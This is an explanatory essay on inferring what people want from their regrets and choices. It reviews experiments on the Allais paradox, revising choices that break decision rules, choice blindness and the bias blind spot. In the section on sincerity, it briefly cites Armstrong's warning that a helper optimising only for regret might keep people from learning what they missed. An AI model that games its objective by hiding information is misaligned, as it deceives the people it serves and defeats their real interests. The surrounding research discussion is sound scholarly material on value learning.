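Let *α* be how much more she values the sword than the phone. Let *β* be how much she likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" whatever the gift, and let *γ* and *δ* be what the sword and the phone respectively add to that liking. After a sword, "happy" is then worth *β* + *γ* more to her than "unhappy", and after a phone it is worth *β* + *δ* more. If she always chooses the better remark, her behaviour requires

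*β* + *γ* ≥ 0 ≥ *β* + *δ*.

If she always chooses the worse remark, both signs reverse. Neither case constrains *α*, because she did nothing to affect which gift she got. This leaves four kinds of person who would say the same things.

| What she wants | What she would like to say about it | How she picks her words | If her regret is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sword | The truth | Always the best remark | Possible |
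| The phone | A lie | Always the best remark | Ruled out |
| The sword | A lie | Always the worst remark | Possible |
| The phone | The truth | Always the worst remark | Ruled out |

Trusting her regret means requiring *α* to be at least zero, which rules out both people who want the phone but not the bungling liar in the third row. She wants the sword and means to hide this by complaining when she gets it, but she chooses her words so badly that she tells the truth by accident. An observer who trusts what she says therefore has no reason to reject this account of her.

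Observing more of her behaviour helps. Suppose she can act to make the sword a more likely gift. If she does, and later says she is happy with the sword, the simplest account is that she is sensible and honest. If she had tried to avoid the sword and then said she was happy with it, the simplest account would be that she always picks the worst option. Someone who thinks she is a bungling liar could say that she is good at getting gifts and terrible at choosing words, but that explanation requires a more complicated planner, and it becomes harder to believe as she repeats the pattern in new situations. An observer who assumes she is telling the truth about the gift can use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account from its reversal, which simplicity alone could not do.

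People are not always sincere. Someone thanking a beloved but formal relative will say she is happy with almost anything, and someone who sounds unhappy may be talking about something else. If an observer trusts regret only "depending on the context", a defender of any strange account of someone's preferences can blame the context for remarks that do not fit. To prevent this, someone would have to describe in detail which contexts count. Armstrong suggests asking people whether a particular expression of regret was genuine and trusting their answers, or looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body. He also warns that regret needs balancing with other assumptions, because a helper who relied on it alone would only try to minimise regret, and might succeed by never letting people find out what they had missed.

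### The Allais paradox

Experimenters have mostly studied regret about decisions, by showing people that their choices break a rule and asking whether they want to change anything. The best-known example is the *Allais paradox*, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. It can be illustrated by a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions of dollars.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
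|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D pays more. But on tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. If we cover the last column, which shows those tickets, the two choices are identical. According to the *sure-thing principle*, people should ignore outcomes that their options share, so someone who picks A should also pick C. The *independence* axiom applies the same idea to gambles with stated probabilities.

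The statistician Leonard Savage made the sure-thing principle part of his theory of rational choice, but he broke it himself when he first faced Allais's problem. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, he then laid out the problem in tickets, saw that the two choices he faced matched, and reversed one of his answers, persuaded that it had been an error. He thought that preferences can be wrong only in a subtler sense than the ordinary one.

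Most people do not have Savage's reason for siding with the principle. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested whether others would agree with him. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary prizes, showed them an argument for the choices they had not made, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments on both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the principle more convincing, but in the Allais problem most of them chose as the principle requires.

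In an earlier study, Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) discussed several such rules with business executives for about half an hour. Most of their choices followed the rules either at the start or after the discussion. But the executives may have found out what MacCrimmon, an expert on decisions, thought. In Slovic and Tversky's procedure, the result may depend on how well each argument was written. Both methods measure the effect of persuasion along with people's own views.

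### Endorsing a rule before breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid this problem by letting people choose their own rules. They call a choice a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not have made it had she known that it did. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

1. Participants saw 18 rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Either decision could affect their pay.
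2. They made 33 choices between gambles, many of which the researchers had taken from earlier studies in which people broke the rules.
3. They saw each of their choices that conflicted with a rule they had endorsed. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

In one example, a participant has endorsed the rule that if she picks an option from three, she should still pick it when one of the others is removed. From black, grey and white, she picks black, which offers a 20 per cent chance of $10. From black and grey alone, she picks grey, which offers a 40 per cent chance of $6. White has the same chance of winning as black but a smaller prize, so it may have made black look good by comparison. The screen shows both choices beside the rule, with an explanation that following the rule would have led to a different choice.

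Six of the 18 rules were standard axioms. Six more were decoys that reversed the axioms, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A". The last six were meaningless and made the pairs of axioms and decoys harder to spot. The decoys measured how many people would endorse any rule an experimenter showed them, whether out of politeness, confusion or a wish to avoid making decisions.

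The table gives the results as percentages. The last three columns show what people did about conflicts with a rule they had endorsed.

| Rule | Endorsed the rule | Endorsed its reverse | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an unchosen option should not change the choice | 83 | 12 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Dominance: take a gamble that is at least as likely to beat every amount | 90 | 9 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
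| Transitivity: A over B and B over C means A over C | 83 | 11 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not reverse the choice | 83 | 14 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that two gambles share should not reverse the choice | 82 | 15 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 85 | 5 | 79 | 0 | 13 |

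People were no more likely to follow a rule if they had endorsed it. They broke rules they had endorsed 30 per cent of the time and other rules 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be chance. When they saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. When the rule was a decoy, they changed their choices in 20 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 35 per cent.

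Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that breaking these rules is often a mistake by people's own standards. They don't say always, because people left 37 per cent of the conflicts with the standard rules unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of these. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, the share of conflicts left unresolved rose from 33 per cent the first time people could revise under a given rule to 65 per cent the last time.

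The results in the table also vary widely around the average. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that irrelevant alternatives and transitivity were the only rules for which people revised their choices reliably more often to fit the standard rule than to fit its reverse. In their new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans, 78 per cent endorsed the rule and 51 per cent endorsed its reverse. People who had broken a rule they endorsed corrected, on average, 21 per cent of their violations of the standard rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its reverse. The original finding held, but the effect was much smaller. The reverse rule makes no sense, so many of the participants who endorsed it probably misunderstood the task.

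The lack of a reliable difference for the other four rules is weaker evidence than it may seem. People corrected 79 per cent of their violations of consistency, the highest figure for any rule, but the comparison showed no reliable difference because so few people endorsed the reverse that there were only seven conflicts to compare with. The result for independence is more informative. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its reverse in 31 per cent as well.

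Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for violations of independence that are hard to reconcile. In line with Slovic and Tversky, they describe the violations as a rejection of the rule, which would require people to see that they are breaking it. But they also suggest that people may not see this, because rules about mixed gambles are hard to apply.

### Asking whether two situations are the same

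In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments for retirement. They presented the same investments in several ways, without showing the students any general rules. For example, a student might see an investment once as a tree with two stages of chance and once as a single list of the chances of each final outcome. If her choices differed, the researchers showed her both on one screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. She could then change one choice, both or neither.

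Armstrong thinks people ask a similar question about one another, whether two situations are the same in every way that matters. The students often decided that they were. Those who came to both sessions revised 46.0 per cent of the pairs in which their choices differed. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies in their choices fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. Before the students made any choices, the researchers had told them about a game-show winner whose preferences among three prizes ran in a circle. More than half said they could imagine feeling the same way.

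One kind of inconsistency did not decline, and its rate was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Some students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment depending on whether they had turned down a safe option to reach that choice. Standard theory treats the rejected option as irrelevant because it is no longer available. These students may have thought that what they had given up was a good reason to choose differently, but the researchers could not find a single theory that explained the pattern.

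Some students also gave reasons. When they kept an inconsistency, 56.8 per cent of the reasons were that the situations really were different, and 24.9 per cent were that some of the options were equally good. When they removed one, 45.7 per cent were that the first choice had been a mistake, and 38.4 per cent were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count this change in what students wanted as support for the rule, because the students had come to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, it means the earlier choice was right for what the student wanted at the time.

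### When people break rules on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They suspected that silly decoys had made the standard rules look better by comparison, so they left them out. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and let people reconsider all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule.

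The gambles gave people a possible reason to break the rules. One has a 38 per cent chance of paying nothing, a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and a 20 per cent chance of paying €30. The other has a 42 per cent chance of paying nothing, a 38 per cent chance of paying €9 and the same chance of paying €30. The first is better by the dominance rule. But the display shows a 20 per cent chance that the first gamble pays nothing while the second pays €30. A woman who knows how bitterly she would regret missing the €30 might choose the second. She then wants to avoid regret, so it belongs in her reward function, and her choice is not a sign that her planner failed.

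In the main experiment, 237 participants, mostly undergraduates in Bonn, made choices that could break four rules. Endorsement of the rules ranged from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if they ended up doing neither. By this test, about 70 per cent of the clear violations were intentional, but for dominance, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

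Much of the disagreement with the earlier result comes from whose choices the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the rule they broke, which left out anyone who disliked the rule. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, including from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance.

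Their wider count has the opposite weakness. About seven in ten of the violations they call intentional came from people who never endorsed the rule and did not change their minds. Declining to endorse a rule only meant choosing for oneself, and someone might prefer that because she enjoys choosing or expects to follow the rule anyway. If she then broke the rule, gave it little thought and changed nothing, she would count as having broken it on purpose. The other three in ten came from people who endorsed a rule, broke it and then gave it up, which is better evidence of intention.

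The experiments also tested different rules. Herweg's team left out independence and irrelevant alternatives, and people in the earlier experiment had corrected most of their violations of the irrelevant alternatives rule. The team's "consistency" rule was also more demanding, because it required people to treat two gambles alike if they offered the same prizes with the same chances, even when different numbers on the die won each prize. Neither result is an overall rate of mistakes. People often correct a choice that changed when an unchosen option disappeared, but they are much less willing to give up a choice they can defend as a way to avoid regret.

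### Whether the procedure teaches the answer

A sceptic could say that these experiments create the regret they report. A participant reads that her choice conflicts with a rule, guesses that the researcher wants her to agree with the rule, and changes her choice. Some of the results fit this explanation. In the online experiment on independence, people changed their choices to fit the reverse rule as often as to fit the real one. People with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule, whereas people with above-average scores did each about equally often. If people revised their choices because of insight, we would expect more careful reasoners to do it more.

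The decoys answer part of the objection. Across the six rules, people changed their choices to fit a standard rule more than twice as often as to fit its reverse. The people who endorsed the decoys may have been unusually confused, but the difference is similar among those who had endorsed both a rule and its reverse. They changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 40 per cent of conflicts and the reverse in 19 per cent. If changes to fit a nonsensical rule measure deference, deference explains a good part of the revisions but not all.

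Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed, and the students made them inconsistent only 1.9 per cent of the time. This shows that people do not change their answers just because someone asks about them, but it does not show how they respond when someone points out a clash, since these pairs had none. The second session, two to four weeks later, provides better evidence. The students began it with fewer inconsistencies than they had at the start of the first, even when the sums of money were different. They had learned something that lasted, though it may have been which answers researchers like.

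The strongest evidence that people recognise some of their own mistakes unaided comes from experiments that never mention a rule of rational choice. Breig and Feldman, whose work Benjamin's team reviews, let people revise some of their earlier choices between gambles. A score for how well the choices fitted standard theory, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Gaudeul and Crosetto let people change their minds for 20 seconds while choosing. The attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, appeared in people's first choices but not in their final ones. Nobody had told them that the inferior option should not matter, so they seem to have recognised at least that influence as a mistake by themselves.

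Even so, calling the first choice the mistake requires an assumption. Nielsen and Rehbeck explicitly assume that the later choice is a better guide because the person has more information when she makes it. That is reasonable for someone who misread a table. It is less clearly reasonable for someone who says the questions changed what she wants, but economists who use revised choices to measure welfare need the assumption to hold for her too.

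### Invented reasons

People may also be wrong about why they chose as they did. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the stockings' position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

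Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not observe the causes of their behaviour but infer a plausible cause from ideas they share with the people around them. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same causes that participants reported. If this is right, a person who calls her own choice a mistake may be relying on the same shared ideas as an onlooker, and their agreement is not independent evidence that the choice was a mistake.

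Critics think the stocking study shows less than this. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) point out that shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one if it seemed no worse. Each shopper would then have chosen by apparent quality, just as she said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report something they could not have seen. The effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, and each shopper knew only about herself.

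*Choice blindness* is harder to explain in this way. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. On some trials, the researchers used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter even counting those they said afterwards they had suspected. On the other swapped trials, they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked was not wearing any.

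The same group later found similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket, and with answers to a questionnaire about moral principles. Melanie Sauerland and colleagues independently found that people sometimes accept altered versions of their own reports of past misbehaviour. But the effect depends on how people are led to think about their choice. Before asking people about the photograph, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) had an interviewer help them recall in detail how they had chosen. These people detected 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with 33 per cent without the interview. People can therefore know more about their choices than they usually report without patient questioning. It also matters that the faces were often similar and that little depended on the choice.

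For the experiments on rules, this means that what people did with their choices is better evidence than the reasons they gave. But the choices are also open to some doubt. In a follow-up, Johansson and colleagues (2014) let people choose again between the same faces, and those who had accepted a swapped photograph became more likely to pick the face they had been handed. Being told what they had chosen changed what they chose next, and every revision experiment that shows people their earlier choices may influence them in a similar way.

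The bidders in the anchoring experiment were in the same position as the shoppers. A student could remember her digits and her bid, but could not know what she would have bid with different digits. She has no memory of being swayed by them, so if she now calls her bid a mistake, she is relying on the researchers' comparison of bids across the class and on her own view that the digits should not have mattered.

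## Why people find more bias in others than in themselves

People tend to rate themselves as less biased than others, which psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. For example, a student who cannot remember her digits influencing her may still believe that they influenced the rest of the class. This tendency complicates Armstrong's puzzle about agreement, because people who share the same ideas about error may still reach different verdicts if they each make an exception for themselves.

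### How large the gap is

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, using neutral words such as "tendency". These included taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and the halo effect, in which people overrate someone's abilities because she is attractive. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency. Their ratings averaged 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

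Because Stanford students might be less biased than the average American, the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves as less biased, with averages of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, although the difference was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases. A class cannot be less biased than its own average member, so some students must have been wrong, but the ratings do not show which ones.

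Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a standard questionnaire of 14 biases and gave it to 661 American online workers. About 85 per cent rated themselves as less biased than others, and only one person clearly rated themselves as more biased. In an earlier group, scores were fairly stable when people retook the test eight days later. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, had 653 Americans and Canadians each rate seven of the same 14 biases. They then used a different set of six biases, including anchoring, with another 404 people. The last column of the table divides each gap between ratings of self and others by the length of the rating scale, because some scales ran from 1 to 9 and others from 1 to 7.

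| Study | People compared themselves with | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues, 24 students | The average American | 1.44 | 18% |
| Pronin and colleagues, 30 students | The average classmate | 0.80 | 10% |
| Scopelliti and colleagues, 661 online workers | The average American | 1.48 | 25% |
| Mandel and colleagues, 653 online participants | The average survey respondent | 0.53 | 9% |
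| Mandel and colleagues, 404 online participants | The average survey respondent | 0.48 | 8% |

The gap is much larger when people compare themselves with the average American. The samples differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests part of the gap comes from a low opinion of the general public. The first group of students also rated a parent, whom they judged less biased than the average American and about as biased as themselves. Pronin and colleagues attribute this to reluctance to claim superiority over a parent. It might also mean people excuse anyone they know well.

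The smaller gap is still well established. It was 0.45 and 0.40 standard deviations in the two experiments by Mandel and colleagues, which psychologists would call moderate. They report that Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) replicated the original effects in preregistered experiments, and that other researchers have found a blind spot in children and in forensic experts. The samples in the table are all North American, so we can't tell from them whether the gap is as large in other societies.

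### Whether people who claim to be less biased are right

Some people must be less biased than average, so Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) tested whether those who claim to be are right. They asked people about classic errors of reasoning, such as judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. People tended to rate themselves as less prone than others to every error, and this blind spot was slightly larger in those who scored higher on measures of thinking ability. People who claimed to be less prone to an error were generally no better at avoiding it.

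A magazine article about this study was headlined "Why smart people are stupid". A forum post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected that West's team had said nearly the opposite, noting that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability, although the blind spot was an exception.

Later studies conflict on how ability relates to the blind spot. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots did slightly worse on questions with a tempting wrong answer, but no better or worse on six tests of decision-making skill. Mandel and colleagues, who gave people a short ability test instead of relying on remembered exam scores, found a correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot in both experiments. These relationships are all weak and may depend on which biases the researchers ask about.

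Mandel's team also measured whether people showed the biases they had rated. For anchoring, participants rated the average respondent's susceptibility at 4.46 out of 7 and their own at 3.93. Yet they were strongly anchored as a group, with an average answer of 190 to one version of the question and 845 to the other. Those who claimed to be unusually resistant to anchoring were not reliably less affected. Of the six biases, only the halo effect was weaker in people who claimed to be less prone to it. The researchers used one short task per bias, which could have missed a weak relationship, but so far we can infer very little about how biased a person is from her claim to be less biased than others.

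### Looking inward for bias

Suppose a man thinks an attractive speaker gave an excellent talk, and he asks himself whether her looks affected his opinion. He remembers her arguments but no moment at which he gave her credit for her looks, so he concludes that they had no effect. When a friend praises the same speaker, he cannot inspect the friend's thoughts, so he relies on what the friend says and what he knows about people in general, and suspects that the speaker's looks helped. He tested himself differently, by searching his memory, which would rarely reveal a bias because people are mostly unaware of a bias while it is operating.

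If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear for failings that people notice in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked their second class about three of these: putting things off, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long a task will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates, 5.68 against 5.05, but the difference could be chance. The researchers then surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport about a wider range of biases. The travellers rated themselves about half a point less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but no less prone to those that are easy to notice.

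The biases that were hard to notice were mostly also the embarrassing ones. Six psychology students had rated each bias for embarrassment and difficulty of noticing, and the travellers' claims correlated more strongly with embarrassment (0.70) than with difficulty of noticing (0.42). Vanity could therefore explain the results about as well as introspection. The researchers thought that difficulty of noticing and embarrassment were connected, because people who often notice a failing in themselves come to see it as common and forgivable.

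Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) asked students more directly how they had made their ratings. The students said they relied more on their own thoughts and motives when rating themselves, and more on how people generally behave when rating others. Mandel and colleagues only partly reproduced this. Their participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases, and they relied on general behaviour only slightly more for other people (4.80 out of 7) than for themselves (4.67). They reported practically the same amount of introspection for both. This supports the explanation only weakly, although people may also be wrong about how they reached their ratings.

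### Taking one's own view as the facts

In a review of the research, Pronin (2007) identifies another source of the blind spot: people's conviction that they see things as they are, which psychologists call *naive realism*. Someone with this conviction expects other sensible people to agree with her once they have seen the same evidence. If they don't, she looks for whatever is distorting their view, and bias is a ready explanation. She has no similar reason to examine her own view, because it matches what she takes to be the facts.

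Introspection and naive realism predict different judgements of allies. People cannot observe an ally's thoughts any more than an opponent's, so if the blind spot came only from introspection, they should find both equally biased. If it comes from naive realism, they should see less bias in the ally. Pronin and colleagues mention early survey results from Northern Ireland in which supporters and opponents of a union with Britain each thought the other side more prone to bias than their own. Naive realism could explain this result, but so could simple loyalty to one's own side.

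The researchers also tested what happens when two people disagree. Twenty pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and one member of each pair, chosen at random, was told that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student told she had done well thought the test more valid than her partner did. These students then read about people's tendency to approve of tests they do well on, and rated how much each person's score had influenced her opinion of the test. On average, they rated this influence at 4.30 out of 7 for their partners and 3.57 for themselves.

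Almost all of this difference came from the successful students. They rated their own opinions at 3.67 and their partners' at 5.00, whereas the unsuccessful students gave ratings of 3.40 and 3.60, which did not differ reliably. Naive realism should affect both groups equally, since both faced someone who disagreed with them. Perhaps people are more suspicious of a complaint about a test from someone who failed it than of praise from someone who passed. The experiment included no pairs who agreed, so it cannot show whether disagreement caused the suspicion.

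People with large blind spots seem to trust their own first impressions. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects, showed them someone else's guess, and let them revise their own. People with large blind spots moved about 16 per cent of the way towards the other guess, and people with small ones about 22 per cent.

### Wanting to think well of oneself

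The simplest explanation is that people flatter themselves. They like to think they are better than average, and being unbiased is a good quality. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and asked how they would score on an accurate, objective measure. Only 24 per cent of the 79 thought they would score lower than they had rated themselves. Another 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate, and 13 per cent said they had been too modest. If about half of the 91 were above average, at most 58 per cent of the 79 could have been right.

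People with a large blind spot sometimes underrate themselves, which a wish to flatter themselves would not explain. Scopelliti and colleagues had 156 people compare themselves with others at two easy tasks, using a computer mouse and copying and pasting text, and at two hard ones, juggling and programming a computer. Most people forget that easy tasks are easy for everyone and hard ones hard for everyone, so they overrate themselves at easy tasks and underrate themselves at hard ones. People with larger blind spots made both errors more.

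The link with personality is also weak. The blind spot was unrelated to narcissism, and only slightly larger in people with high self-esteem. It correlated somewhat more strongly (0.25) with claiming to have heard of things that do not exist. A wish to look good probably contributes to the blind spot, especially for embarrassing biases, but it does not seem to be the main cause.

### Whether the questions create the gap

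The gap might also come partly from how researchers ask the question. Participants read that people show a certain tendency and then rate how strongly the average person shows it, so they have already been told the answer. They aren't told how strongly they show it themselves, so they are free to give any rating. Mandel and colleagues reasoned that if this is what happens, ratings of others should cluster above the midpoint of the scale and ratings of oneself should be more spread out. They found both patterns. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, but only 50 per cent rated themselves above it.

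The greater spread is weak evidence, because the participants all rated the same average person but each rated a different self. The earlier surveys also suggest that the wording does not explain the whole gap. For the second class, Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" in the descriptions, and the students still rated themselves as less biased. The students also read a similar description of the tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, but did not rate themselves as less prone to it. If the wording alone produced the gap, the gap should have appeared for that tendency too.

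### What differs when people explain their own behaviour

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, connect the blind spot to an older idea. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character. A man who trips blames the loose paving stone, while an onlooker thinks he is clumsy.

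Textbooks described this *actor-observer difference* for decades, but it turned out to be very small. In *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006), Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies and found average effects between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he measured it. People did blame the situation more for their own failures than for other people's, but they credited it less for their own good outcomes. The actor-observer difference therefore cannot be the general reason people find more bias in others.

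Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson (2007) argued that researchers had been looking for the wrong difference between how people explain their own behaviour and how they explain other people's. When people explain something they did on purpose, they mostly give reasons, meaning the beliefs and wants they acted on. Observers give reasons too, but they mention the background to those reasons, such as upbringing, mood or personality, more often than the person who acted does. When observers do give a reason, it is more often a want than a belief. People also tend to state their own beliefs as facts, while observers label them as beliefs.

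The student who bid $50 might say, "It's a good keyboard." An onlooker might say that she wanted it, that she thought it was good, or that she had just written down the number 80. The student's remark leaves no room for a mistake because it describes only the keyboard. The onlooker's last remark explains how she came to value the keyboard as she did, and that process is where people would look for a bias. The student and the onlooker can therefore reach different verdicts about whether she was biased, even if they agree on all the facts.

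### When disagreement is a reason to suspect bias

Some of the bias blind spot may be reasonable. Kelly argues that someone who holds a view is often rationally committed to thinking that her opponents are biased. This follows fairly directly from his account of bias as a systematic departure from a norm, if the norm is accuracy.

Suppose Anna and Ben value the same ten houses, and all of Anna's figures are about £20,000 higher than Ben's. If Ben believes his own figures, he has to believe that hers are consistently too high. By Kelly's definition, he has to think she is biased, even if he knows nothing about her motives or methods. Anna has to think he is biased for the same reason. They haven't reasoned badly, and they didn't need to be vain or misjudge the value of introspection to reach these conclusions.

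Ben has reason to think Anna's errors are systematic because all ten of her figures differ from his in the same direction. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, this would happen by chance only once in 512 times. If they had valued only one house, Ben would still have to think that Anna had made an error, but it could be random. If her figures were above his for five houses and below for the other five, he could put the differences down to carelessness.

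However, the pattern shows only that at least one of them is probably biased. It is just as likely if Ben's figures are too low as if Anna's are too high, so it gives no reason to suspect one more than the other. Ben's accusation depends entirely on his confidence in his own figures, and learning that an equally experienced valuer disagrees is a reason to be less confident. To find out who is biased, he needs information that does not depend on his own valuations, such as the houses' sale prices or whether either of them earns a commission on high valuations.

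Kelly's conclusion also depends on his broad definition of bias. If Anna's figures were all too high because she had misread the instructions and counted the garages as living space, the reviewer of his book would presumably call her mistaken but not biased. Under that narrower definition, Ben must still think that Anna is regularly wrong, but he needs further evidence to call her biased.

The argument has less force when people want different things. House prices give Anna and Ben a common standard, so they cannot both be right. If Anna bids $50 for a keyboard and Ben bids $20, both bids may be right, because each may match what the keyboard is worth to the person bidding. Ben would have to call her bid biased only if he also made a normative assumption, such as that the keyboard should be worth the same to both of them.

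Some blindness to one's own bias is hard to avoid even in principle. Ben can admit that he often values houses too low, but he cannot sensibly value a house at £300,000 while believing that figure is too low, because he would then raise it. People can therefore recognise biases in their past judgements, or in their judgements generally, more easily than in the one they are making now. That may be why the students readily admitted to underestimating how long their work would take, since they could see the error once they had missed a deadline.

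### Agreeing about the fault but not about who has it

These surveys give some indirect evidence that people agree on which tendencies are faults. The six psychology students who rated how badly each bias reflects on a person agreed fairly well with one another, and the airport travellers, who never saw those ratings, most strongly denied the biases the students had rated worst. People would have little reason to deny a tendency they thought harmless. But the travellers did not claim to be less prone than others to the more creditable biases, which included trusting strangers too much and thinking too highly of one's friends. Their denials therefore show which tendencies people find discreditable, but only roughly which ones they consider mistakes.

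How much disagreement the blind spot causes about particular cases depends on whom people exempt from bias. Suppose each of the 55 students in the anchoring experiment believed that the digits had swayed everyone except herself. Then 54 students would call any given bid biased, and only the bidder would disagree. If the class instead split into two nearly equal camps, each convinced that only the other was biased, opinion on every bid would be divided almost in half. In the first situation, a helper trying to judge whether a bid was a mistake could learn what most of the class thought by asking any student except the bidder.

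## How far the judgements agree, and why

Asking any student except the bidder to judge a bid would work only if the class agreed, and nobody checked whether they did. Armstrong's claim that people agree could mean that two onlookers would give the same verdict on a bid, that an onlooker and the bidder would, or only that people consider anchoring in general a bias. People might agree on that last point but disagree about which bids anchoring distorted, since nobody knows what a particular student would have offered with other digits.

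### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of agreement, how often two people give the same verdict, can be high even if they are guessing. Suppose two observers each label 100 acts without looking at them, calling 90 rational and 10 errors. They will both call about 81 acts rational (0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent) and about 1 act an error (0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent), so they will agree on about 82 acts by chance.

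Statisticians correct for this with a figure called *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two observers agree on 90 acts, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. This corrected figure better describes how far they recognise the same mistakes, because they share only five of the ten errors each identified. The raw figure of 90 per cent agreement would be misleading on that question.

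Agreement also depends on which cases observers are asked to judge. Observers asked about a sneeze and a letter of resignation will agree that only the letter was deliberate, and a list full of such contrasts will produce a high correlation between their judgements. The same observers might disagree about every case on a list of impulse purchases.

### Verdicts on single acts

No survey seems to have reported how often a broad sample of people agree when they sort everyday acts into mistakes and things the person wanted. The closest measurements are of agreement about whether an act was intentional. In a 1997 study by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe, described in *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003), people rated 20 behaviours from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely intentional). Any two people's ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, and each person's ratings correlated at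 0.80 on average with those of the rest of the group. About half the participants had first read a definition of "intentional", but this made no difference to how well they agreed.

The study also gives a reliability of 0.99, which describes the average of the whole group's ratings. If pairs of people correlate at 0.64, the average of 50 people's ratings will have a reliability of about 0.99, because individual differences cancel out. The 0.64 correlation is a better guide to whether two onlookers will agree.

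Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the study with 46 people and then with 817, and again found high agreement. The ratings followed a similar pattern whether participants imagined doing the acts or watching them, but those who imagined doing the acts rated them as more intentional on average.

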